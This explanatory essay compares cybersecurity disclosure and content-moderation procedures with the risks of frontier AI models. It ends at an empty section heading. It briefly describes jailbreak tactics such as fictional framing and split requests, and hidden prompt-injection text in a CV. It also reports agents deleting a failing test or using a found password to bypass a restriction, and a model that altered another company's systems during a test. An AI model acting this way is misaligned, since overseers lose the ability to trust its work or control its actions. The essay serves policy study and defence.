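# Where cybersecurity and content-moderation methods fit frontier AI risk, and where they fail

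## The borrowed procedures and what each takes for granted

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, and the governments that oversee those companies, have borrowed much of their approach to flaws and misuse from two older fields. Cybersecurity supplied coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately and publishes after a delay, and the idea that the law should protect people who test systems in good faith. Online platforms supplied notice and takedown, the trust-and-safety team, and the rule that a service is not legally liable for what its users post. These procedures depend on conditions that are easy to overlook because the procedures are so familiar in their original fields. For example, a security patch requires code that someone can correct, and a takedown notice requires a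 file at a known address.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as any condition or behavior of a system that lets someone break its security policy, written or unwritten. For example, a program has a vulnerability if it lets a stranger read other people's files. Outsiders find many such flaws after release. Publishing a flaw at once warns users but also gives attackers a method before a fix exists, and users remain exposed if the finder keeps quiet and someone else discovers it. Most software makers and researchers have settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then tells everyone.

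The finder (or someone acting as reporter) informs the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product. Deployers, the organizations that run the product, install the fix. Sometimes a coordinator steps in, because the reporter is inexperienced, the parties have fallen out or the same flaw affects many vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has played that part since its founding in 1988. A case that goes through CERT/CC usually runs like this:

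1. A researcher reports the flaw and asks for help.
2. Staff check the report and decide whether to take the case (the triage step). They turn away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or their time is short.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. Until then the flaw is under embargo, which means that the parties keep it from the public.
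4. The vendor develops and tests a patch and, where possible, passes it privately to other vendors whose products depend on the same code.
5. The vendor or CERT/CC gives the flaw a public identifier. The vendor and the reporter comment on a draft advisory, usually a week or two before publication.
6. On the agreed date CERT/CC, the vendor and often the researcher publish advisories that describe the flaw and explain how to get the patch.

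CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline, after which CERT/CC publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule to a security mailing list in October of that year. The reasoning is that a shorter limit would gain little, because large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet, while with no deadline researchers tend to conclude that only publicity will make the vendor act, and they publish on their own. CERT/CC publishes sooner if there is evidence that attackers already use the flaw, and later if fixing it means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Deadlines vary between organizations, and the security company VulnCheck allows 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

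An advisory is useful to the extent that its readers can act on it. In 2004 CERT/CC responded to a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser, by advising people to "use a different browser". Some thought this outrageous at the time, but an ordinary user could follow the advice in ten minutes. Householder and colleagues ask how the public would react to "drive a different car" or "use a different bank". They also warn that announcing a problem without offering a remedy can leave attackers better off.

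The system relies on two shared forms of record-keeping. One is the CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalog number that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation has maintained the catalog since 1999, according to ITPro's *MITRE CVE program handed last minute reprieve amid funding lapse concerns*. About 90% of the material comes from voluntary contributors around the world, The Record reported, and many of the organizations with authority to issue numbers are the vendors themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, requires these organizations to count flaws by whether they are "independently fixable". If one error arises only when another does, the pair gets one number, and if ten products contain the same faulty code, they also share one. An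 organization may not refuse a number merely because the product is an AI system. A flaw can get a number before any fix exists, but counting this way still requires some idea of what a separate fix would be.

The other is the severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Vulnerability Metrics* that its own scores cover only a flaw's innate characteristics. They leave out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much a particular organization stands to lose, so NIST warns that CVSS does not measure risk. When a vendor withholds the details, NIST's analysts assume the worst, so a flaw they know nothing about scores 10. The analysts no longer get to every entry in the catalog. Submissions rose 263% between 2020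 and 2025, and since April 2026 NIST (2026) has promptly analyzed only entries that meet its priority criteria.

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to patch the flaw. Householder and colleagues already saw in 2017 that this was hard for connected devices, such as a home router whose owner will never update it or a sensor on a pipeline in a remote forest that someone may have to visit in person. The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw on its own servers within hours, which is convenient for users, but it often gives no public notice, so outsiders can't learn from the flaw. Disclosure is also becoming a legal duty in some places. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

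### Notice and takedown

A website that lets the public upload files will sooner or later host something unlawful. In the United States, copyright was the first field to get a detailed procedure for this, when Congress added section 512 to the copyright act in 1998. Congress feared that crippling damages for users' infringements would scare off investment in internet services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. Congress therefore offered hosts protection from such damages in return for cooperation.

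The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps for copyright takedowns. The copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and identifies and locates the infringing material. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and declares, under penalty of perjury, that he or she is entitled to act for the owner. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the person who uploaded it. That person can reply with a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury, stating that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must then restore the material within ten to fourteen business days, but no sooner, unless the original sender reports having filed a lawsuit.

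In February 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a short home video on YouTube of her small son dancing to a Prince song, and it went through the whole notice-and-takedown cycle. Universal Music sent a notice, YouTube took the video down, Lenz sent a counter-notice, and YouTube restored it. She then sued Universal, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, before they send a notice. Nobody disputed which video was at issue or where it was.

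According to the U.S. Copyright Office, no service has to honor a notice, but one that does gains protection from money damages. Most hosts find this attractive because a copyright owner could otherwise sue them, so the procedure has little influence over a host that nobody can find or sue. Each notice covers only particular copies, so an owner may need to send another when the same song is uploaded again. Partly for this reason, the law also requires hosts to close the accounts of repeat infringers. The Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* concluded in 2020 that the system had become "unbalanced" and had drifted from what Congress intended. Only copyright owners can use the procedure, so a person who appears in an intimate photograph that someone else took has no claim under section 512. The Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses this gap.

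European law is broader. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted hosts from liability for illegal material if they removed it quickly once they knew of it. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept that principle and added a procedure, called notice and action, for illegal content of every kind. Anyone may submit a notice, which must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, normally a web address. The host must reach a timely and non-arbitrary decision, tell the person who complained, and give the user whose content it restricts a statement of reasons that the user can contest. A European host therefore has to judge whether the complaint is right, while an American host mostly checks whether the notice is complete.

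AI developers already use the American version. The *DMCA Policy* of Ai2, a nonprofit AI developer in Seattle, repeats the statute's requirements for a notice almost word for word and adds a procedure for disputing a removal. Such a notice works well for a file that somebody has placed on Ai2's site, but a complaint about something a model might write in the future would have no location to list.

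### Trust-and-safety teams

Takedown law sets out what a company must do when somebody complains. Trust and safety is the company function that writes rules for users, looks for violations and acts on them, with or without a complaint. Hardly any technology company had such a team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from TSPA, the profession's own association. Site owners and volunteers deleted what they disliked, inconsistently and often with no way to appeal. As social media made the problem larger, the large platforms hired policy writers, moderators and specialists in particular kinds of abuse.

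Content moderation starts with written rules, which on most platforms prohibit far more than the law does. Users and outside groups flag posts, and software scans for known images, spam patterns or suspicious behavior. Human reviewers look at the cases that software cannot settle. If they find a violation, they can issue a warning, label the post or reduce its visibility. More severe responses are removing the post, disabling particular features, suspending the account and banning the user permanently. Under YouTube's copyright rules, for example, three strikes within 90 days lead to termination of the channel, according to the legal-information site Terms.Law. A user who thinks a decision is wrong can usually appeal to another reviewer. US law also requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police.

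The enforcement ladder depends on accounts, because strikes accumulate on them and a ban is a punishment only if the user cannot easily come back under another name. Reviewers also need to be able to recognize a violation from the post itself or from the pattern of behavior around it.

*Trust and Safety's Blindspots* (Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025) argues that the trust-and-safety profession leans toward safety at the expense of free expression. It says companies ban more speech than they must because broad rules lower legal risk, are simpler to enforce worldwide and keep advertisers comfortable. The rules are vague and change often, and users may never learn why a post disappeared. The article judges moderation by Latin American human rights law and relies mostly on legal and historical evidence, so it does not establish how often moderators get a case wrong. Its account of the incentives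 is plausible, though, and an AI company that sets up a trust-and-safety team has several of the same incentives.

### Three meanings of "safe harbor"

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects someone from liability. In debates about AI, the phrase refers to three different protections, so people who agree that AI needs "a safe harbor" may want opposite things.

Section 512 gives hosts a safe harbor with conditions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the main source of platform immunity in the United States, imposes far fewer. Under its central sentence, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", so someone defamed in a post can sue the author but generally not the platform. A companion clause protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith, so moderating some posts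 does not make it liable for the rest. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. The word "another" matters a great deal for AI because a model composes its own sentences, and courts have begun to consider whose information those sentences are.

A researcher safe harbor protects people who test a system for flaws. Such testing can resemble breaking in, and liability under anti-hacking statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether the owner authorized the access. France created a statutory protection in 2016 for people who report a vulnerability in good faith, if they report it only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency (HackerOne lists the provision). More often the protection is a company's promise. CPO Magazine describes disclosure guidelines that recommend assuring good-faith researchers that they will not face hacking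 charges. A company can promise not to sue or close a tester's account, but its promise does not bind prosecutors, which is why some researchers want the protection in law.

The third shelter, a compliance safe harbor, reduces a developer's liability or duties if it has met stated requirements, whereas a researcher safe harbor exposes the developer to more scrutiny. Ohio adopted a compliance safe harbor for data security in 2018. A business that suffers a breach there has a defense against certain lawsuits if it was following a recognized cybersecurity framework. The quality of such a rule depends almost entirely on its requirements. If they reflect real safety, companies have a reason to invest in it, but if they lag behind the technology, injured people lose a remedy and get little in exchange.

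### Weights, safeguards, jailbreaks and agents

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the model's output scores well against examples or other measures of success. The finished weights are stored in a file. No line in that file states how the model will answer a given question, because every answer depends on a great many of the weights at once. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes the workings of AI systems as often opaque even to their developers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, while others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A company that keeps the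 weights on its own servers can still change the model and watch how people use it.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. They may also check who is asking and limit some abilities to vetted customers. Classifiers and access checks run on the company's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

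People get past these measures by jailbreaking, which means wording or arranging a prompt so that the safeguards fail. A user might wrap a forbidden question in a fictional scene or break it into innocent-looking parts. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. A jailbreak seems to be a flaw in the broad sense of a condition or behavior that allows the violation of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. But it may not count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules, which normally exclude a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific error. A classifier that catches most harmful requests and misses some looks very much like such a technique. CERT/CC also reports that in its conversations with AI developers, it is not always clear what "fixing"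 a vulnerability would mean.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps. A program gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. An agent can do damage directly, while a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person follows it. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested. An agent told to make a failing software test pass might delete the test, or use a password it found to get around a restriction. This kind of agentic misbehavior has no attacker to trace and no user to ban. If the model was never released, the misbehavior also has no obvious place in the vulnerability catalog, because the CVE Program advises against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available.

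### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Procedures that depend on it | Why it usually holds in the older field | What may upset it in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can fix the flaw | Coordinated disclosure | A programmer can locate the faulty code, change it and ship a patch | The weights contain no faulty line, and a retrained model may still give way to a reworded prompt |
| Someone outside can see it | Coordinated disclosure, researcher safe harbors | Testers can get hold of the product, and most disputed posts are visible to other users | Outsiders see only the answers of a hosted model and nothing of an unreleased one |
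| A host can remove the item | Notice and takedown | The file sits at a known address on a server the host controls | A model can produce a similar item on request, and copied weights may sit on private machines |
| The harm comes from a third party | Platform immunity, trust and safety | A user wrote the post | The model writes the answer, and an agent may act without any request |
| A user's account shows the danger | Trust and safety | Violations accumulate under one name | A dangerous request can look ordinary, and a downloaded model needs no account |
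| There is time to react | All of them, embargoes above all | A vendor can often prepare a patch within weeks | An agent can finish a harmful action before anyone reviews it |

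## Four views on how far the procedures carry over

People who agree that some of these assumptions fail for frontier AI still disagree about what to do. Some want AI companies to adopt the existing procedures now and correct them along the way. Others would keep the outline of coordinated disclosure but redefine what counts as a flaw, a fix and a serious case. A third group thinks the most important controls have to come before a company releases a model. A fourth wants more effort put into defenses outside the model, such as helping banks and hospitals withstand an attack. These positions are compatible in many respects, and several writers hold two of them.

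### Adopt the procedures now

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, make the most direct case. They write from experience, since one of them runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, and the other has tried to report jailbreaks as an independent researcher. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers keep finding ways past the safeguards on frontier models.
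2. Once a company learns of a jailbreak, it can usually fix it.
3. A researcher who finds a jailbreak often has no safe way to tell the company.
4. Cybersecurity had the same problem and built a working answer decades ago, with CERT/CC as a neutral party between finders and vendors.

They conclude that companies should open year-round reporting channels and publish their grading criteria as soon as possible. Later, an independent clearinghouse should receive reports, notify every affected company under a limited embargo and help the finder publish afterwards. They believe none of this needs a technical breakthrough.

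The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, many embargoes would expire before anything was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

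The two authors argue that AI companies have already borrowed from cybersecurity, but from a recent and worse version of it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. For the most dangerous subjects, these programs bind participants to secrecy with no end date, whereas the older embargoes in cybersecurity lasted a few months. In their view, adopting the security model therefore partly means going back to how it worked before bounties changed it.

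In March 2025, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarized a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. They add that a weakness in one AI system is often present in similar systems. A researcher who tells only one developer therefore leaves the others exposed, and outsiders can rarely list every product built on a model. Software security has a similar problem with shared code and handles it through coordinators. The proposal includes a coordination center for AI, a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers and bounties for flaws. Longpre and Appel would adapt the software procedures to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They also ask that a report about a model's output include how often the bad output appears, which a software bug report seldom needs.

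Veterans of trust and safety make a similar argument about platforms. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on fifteen years in the field, including a period at TikTok. The "techlash" was the public turn against technology companies around 2018, after scandals over election interference, misuse of personal data and incitement to violence. By her account, Islamic State had been posting for years before the platforms set up a joint forum on terrorist content, their first formal way to share intelligence about threats. She says governments reacting to crises wrote blunt laws, such as Germany's NetzDG, which covers illegal online speech. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so AI companies can't expect the two decades that platforms had to learn.

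Vykhrest wants to carry over working habits more than any one procedure. She says companies should put specialists (in child development, for instance) on the product team from the start, publish safety test results including the failures, and prepare for incidents. These habits transfer more easily than a takedown notice, but they are vaguer, and an outsider would have trouble checking whether a company had adopted them. Vykhrest accepts that frontier models bring new technical problems. She also argues that adding safety after launch costs far more than designing it in, so she partly agrees with those who want to act before release.

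In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) point out that the written rules for AI are still thin. Meta's published standards for its social networks run to roughly 80 pages, while the use policy for its AI assistant is just over three. They expect a short ban on "disinformation" to raise the same questions of interpretation that platforms have already had to work through. They also want chatbot users to be able to object to false or harmful content, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Both have a stake in this because they sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, and they give Meta credit for submitting to it. The length of a rulebook is also weak evidence of how well a company enforces it. Carozza and Nossel concede that a chatbot, unlike a platform, supplies the content itself.

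### Keep the form and rebuild the content

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, agree that AI urgently needs something like coordinated disclosure, but argue that the existing process would need substantial changes. They reason that machine-learning models are expected to make mistakes, so a report of a mistake doesn't always reveal a problem. A vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one email that its spam filter missed, and even thousands of such reports might lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter is much more valuable. Some errors, however, are unacceptable even once. Whoever receives a report therefore has to decide case by case whether it shows a real problem or just the expected error rate.

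Flaws in AI models differ from flaws in ordinary software in several ways. A few alarming examples prove little, because the reporter may have picked them from many harmless answers, so some reports need statistical evidence. A model also has no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state, whereas a software tester can usually show that an attacker read a restricted file. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose. The same output can be a failure in a finished assistant but acceptable in a raw model published for others to build on.

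Cattell and colleagues replace "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. They would have independent adjudicators settle disputes. A weakness of this definition is that a model will have few flaws if its developer promises little. They try to limit this problem by extending a model's scope to any use that becomes common, even if the developer didn't plan for it.

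In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which gives a technical reason for caution about borrowed remedies. The post discusses attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The post calls it dangerous to liken this to SQL injection, as security professionals tend to do. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command.

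A database handles commands and stored data differently, and SQL injection became rare once programmers learned to enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data to enforce. David C therefore thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully mitigated. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can confuse the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. For instance, a model reading email from strangers should have no more privileges than a stranger would. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

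One part of this argument seems to apply to jailbreaks. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and a jailbreaker can do the same. The argument as a whole does not transfer directly, since a jailbreaker is usually the model's own user and doesn't need to disguise instructions as data.

British officials were more open to using disclosure programs for jailbreaks. In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post praised the new bounty programs at OpenAI and Anthropic as a useful strategy, much as disclosure helps secure ordinary software. It also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, that developers need sound basic security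 first, and that a program does not automatically make a model safer. The officials left open how developers should mitigate a reported weakness, how to judge its severity without knowing where the model is in use, and how public a program should be. Software security has working answers to all of these questions, though people still argue over the details.

CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, holds that machine-learning vulnerabilities are often fundamentally different from those in conventional software. A model is shaped more by data than by a programmer's logic, so a weakness can be hard to pin down and still easy to exploit. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, calls it an open question whether AI needs its own rules. It finds that only 18% of the vendors mention AI security explicitly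 in those policies, so most have not yet acted on the idea that AI flaws need separate treatment.

Rebuilding takes time, and the history that Cattell and colleagues recount gives some support to people who would rather start at once. Cybersecurity used the CVE catalog for years before the standard classification of software weaknesses and the severity score became established in the mid-2000s. But its practitioners agreed from the start on roughly what a bug was.

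### Act before release

Disclosure reports, takedown notices and user bans all come after somebody has noticed a problem. That is tolerable when each harm is limited and the next version of the product can correct it. It is much less tolerable when a single misuse could kill many people, or when nobody can withdraw the product. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because a developer cannot recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every action before release more important. It adds that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found in its own tests that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

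*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is probably the strongest recent statement by researchers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to prefer looser standards. Tse and colleagues point out that safety plans for frontier models often assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Publishing the weights removes these options. With a hosted model, safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk, so a developer can tolerate a higher level of dangerous capability. The same capability in an open-weight model is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops. They therefore argue that warning thresholds in pre-release tests should be lower for open models.

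Tse and colleagues list many benefits of openness, including independent safety research and use in places without reliable internet access, and they do not conclude that companies should keep their weights private. They note that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so for now the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They leave loss of human control out of the framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

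In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) extends the argument to a demand that the US government review open-weight frontier models too. Its voluntary review program apparently exempts them. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argues that any reason to review closed models also applies to open ones, because the ordinary use of both carries the same risks. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy considers no reason to test it less strictly. He adds that a review must be enforceable, so the government should ban a model that fails.

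MacCarthy takes up two objections. One is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because a user can remove them, sometimes in minutes. He answers that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. This answers only part of the objection, because a reviewer learns little about a determined attacker by testing safeguards that the attacker will delete. The reviewer needs to find out what the model can do without them, and the capability thresholds that Tse and colleagues propose come closer to that.

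The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file that spreads around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people who want to use such a model depend on download sites such as Hugging Face or cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which are subject to US law. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary businesses would not want to go. He relies on international cooperation, above all with China, to deal with models and companies outside US jurisdiction. His reply is persuasive for ordinary businesses but less so for a hostile group with its own hardware.

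*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) sets a much higher bar for blocking a release. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website system Drupal, wrote the essay in July 2026, before MacCarthy's article on the same question appeared. He accepts that release is effectively irreversible and that, for a sufficiently dangerous model, it could be the last chance for meaningful control. But he objects to treating release as the only decision that counts, because whoever builds a product on the model decides what data and tools it can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. He therefore argues that rules should bind each party for what it controls, much as the law sets separate duties for carmakers, drivers and bars.

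Buytaert wants clear evidence of two things before a government blocks a model. The release must make catastrophic harm (mass casualties or something comparably systemic) much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this line, though he thought one eventually would.

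MacCarthy and Buytaert disagree less than their titles suggest. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, and Buytaert would hold developers responsible for testing. They differ mainly on the burden of proof. MacCarthy would keep a model off the market if it failed the assessment, while Buytaert would also require the government to show that a ban would work. That is hard to show whenever a similar model is available abroad, so Buytaert's requirement would probably block very few models. But evidence that a new model makes catastrophe easier would have to come largely from testing before release, which MacCarthy wants to make compulsory. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle course and proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

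### Strengthen society's defenses

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have a different view of where the danger lies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever individual developers do. If they are right, a policy that depends on controlling the model will be fragile. They favor a broad set of defenses in which alignment (getting models to behave as intended) is only one part, and they say that resilience, the most neglected part today, "must become central". Institutions would also need serious reform.

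For misuse, the argument is that most harms require further steps after the model answers. A fraudster with a perfect imitation of a customer's voice still has to persuade a bank to send the money. The bank can stop the fraud by calling the customer back on a known number, without a vulnerability report or help from the developer. This works whether the voice came from a hosted model, a stolen copy or a talented human.

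The position is partly a criticism of people who want to slow AI down. Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI chief executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. Those critics then focus on slowing capability improvements. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out an earlier version of this view and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

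The premise that institutions adopt AI slowly can also count against supporters of resilience. A small water company that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to prepare for attackers who use it, and the attackers can act sooner. Supporters can rightly answer that slowness is a reason to start early, but institutions still need protection while they prepare, and controls on release are one way to give them time.

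Resilience is also hard to plan for without a way to measure it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability to AI-related risks and its ability to cope and adapt. A developer could then assess the countries where people will use a model as well as the model itself. The framework offers a way to compare countries, but it doesn't show how much harm better preparation would prevent.

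### People who hold more than one view

Controls before release and stronger defenses are easy to combine, because a better-prepared society can safely accept a more capable model. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models, considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The company wants to release models in stages while it supports defenders. Tse and colleagues include societal resilience among the four factors they use to estimate the danger of a release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the strongest advocates of better reporting, also want extensive testing of safeguards before a model is released.

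Others would adopt some procedures and rebuild others. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a reporting system that builds on CERT/CC's practice but acknowledges that existing procedures lack precedents for many machine-learning cases. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, urge AI researchers to learn from a long argument in computer security over whether hiding a system's workings protects it. Security researchers mostly concluded that secrecy is a poor main defense, since a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. But Hall and colleagues suspect that disclosure is inherently more complex in AI. For example, if a tester gets a model to reproduce private material from its training data, the tester could reasonably notify the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict.

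Hall and colleagues also mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than cybersecurity, because vulnerabilities in biology, like those in AI, are hard to fix. If so, governments would carry more of the responsibility, and publishing vulnerabilities would be harder to justify, since an embargo makes sense mainly when a fix arrives before it ends.

### The questions in dispute

A company could in principle report flaws, test before release and support outside defenses all at once. The disagreements that remain are mostly about facts, and about who must prove what:

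1. **Can a company fix a reported flaw?** Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it usually can. Those who would rebuild the process expect many repairs to be partial, so that a weakness comes back in a new form.
2. **Can outsiders test models and report what they find?** Advocates of adoption see missing channels and legal risk as the main gap. If the decisive moment comes before release, outsiders need access much earlier than a public reporting channel gives them.
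3. **Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?** The candidates are the developer, a clearinghouse with a common scale, and adjudicators who go by the developer's own description of its model.
4. **Does removal help when a model can produce the same thing again?** Carozza and Nossel want information that a company has removed for good reason to stay out of a chatbot's later answers. That is a much larger demand than deleting a post.
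5. **Can anyone take back model weights?** MacCarthy thinks pressure on hosting and cloud companies would achieve a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues plan for a world in which capable models stay available.
6. **Who is legally answerable for what a model does?** Buytaert would divide responsibility according to control. A platform-style immunity would instead shield the developer, and Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect chatbots not to get one.
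7. **Can a company find the danger by monitoring its users?** Trust-and-safety practice assumes that it often can. A developer that has published its weights cannot see how people use them.
8. **What should happen when an agent misbehaves without being asked?** Buytaert would rely on limited permissions, human approval and the ability to undo an action. MacCarthy would add government review, but Muse Spark altered another company's systems during a test, and a review timed to a model's release can come too late for an accident of that kind.

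## Can a reported model flaw be fixed?

Developers fix a flaw in ordinary software by finding the faulty code, changing it and shipping a new version. Anyone who installs the new version is safe from that flaw, and a tester can check this by rerunning the old attack. An AI company that receives a jailbreak report has no faulty lines of code to find, so it has to choose among responses that differ a good deal in speed, cost and how much of the problem they remove.

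### Five responses to a report

Security professionals distinguish fixing a flaw from mitigating it, though people loosely call almost any response "patching". *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) counts a response as a fix, or remediation, if a patch gets rid of the faulty code or the owner takes the whole system out of use. With a mitigation, the faulty code stays where it is but can do less harm, for example because a filter screens what reaches it.

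In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford program brought together specialists in security, machine learning and law to ask whether standard cybersecurity processes could handle AI vulnerabilities. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that patching a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible, and that retraining can make the model worse at harmless tasks. They expected companies to leave more systems online with known vulnerabilities, relying more on mitigation and less on remediation. Even so, the participants saw no need for separate processes for AI.

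Retraining is the closest thing to a real fix for a jailbreak because it changes the weights that produce the behavior. The vulnerability catalog already includes a similar repair. Spring and colleagues note that Apple dealt with a 2019 flaw in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the repair was. A later version of a retrained model may also lose what an earlier one learned, a risk that software patches usually don't carry.

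A company can also add a classifier or retrain an existing one. This is quicker and doesn't change the model, but it only mitigates the flaw, because the model would still answer a request that got past the classifier. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, can take minutes but is probably the weakest of these measures. A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and other text, as David C of the NCSC pointed out, so a user who got around the old instructions may be able to get around the new ones.

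Restricting access, for instance to customers whose identity the company has checked, reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't change how the model responds to them. Withdrawing the model is the most drastic choice. It counts as remediation under the definition above and stops the jailbreak if the model is hosted, but it also takes the model away from legitimate users. Anthropic cut off public access to its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. None of these measures affects copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

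### What a catalog number would mean

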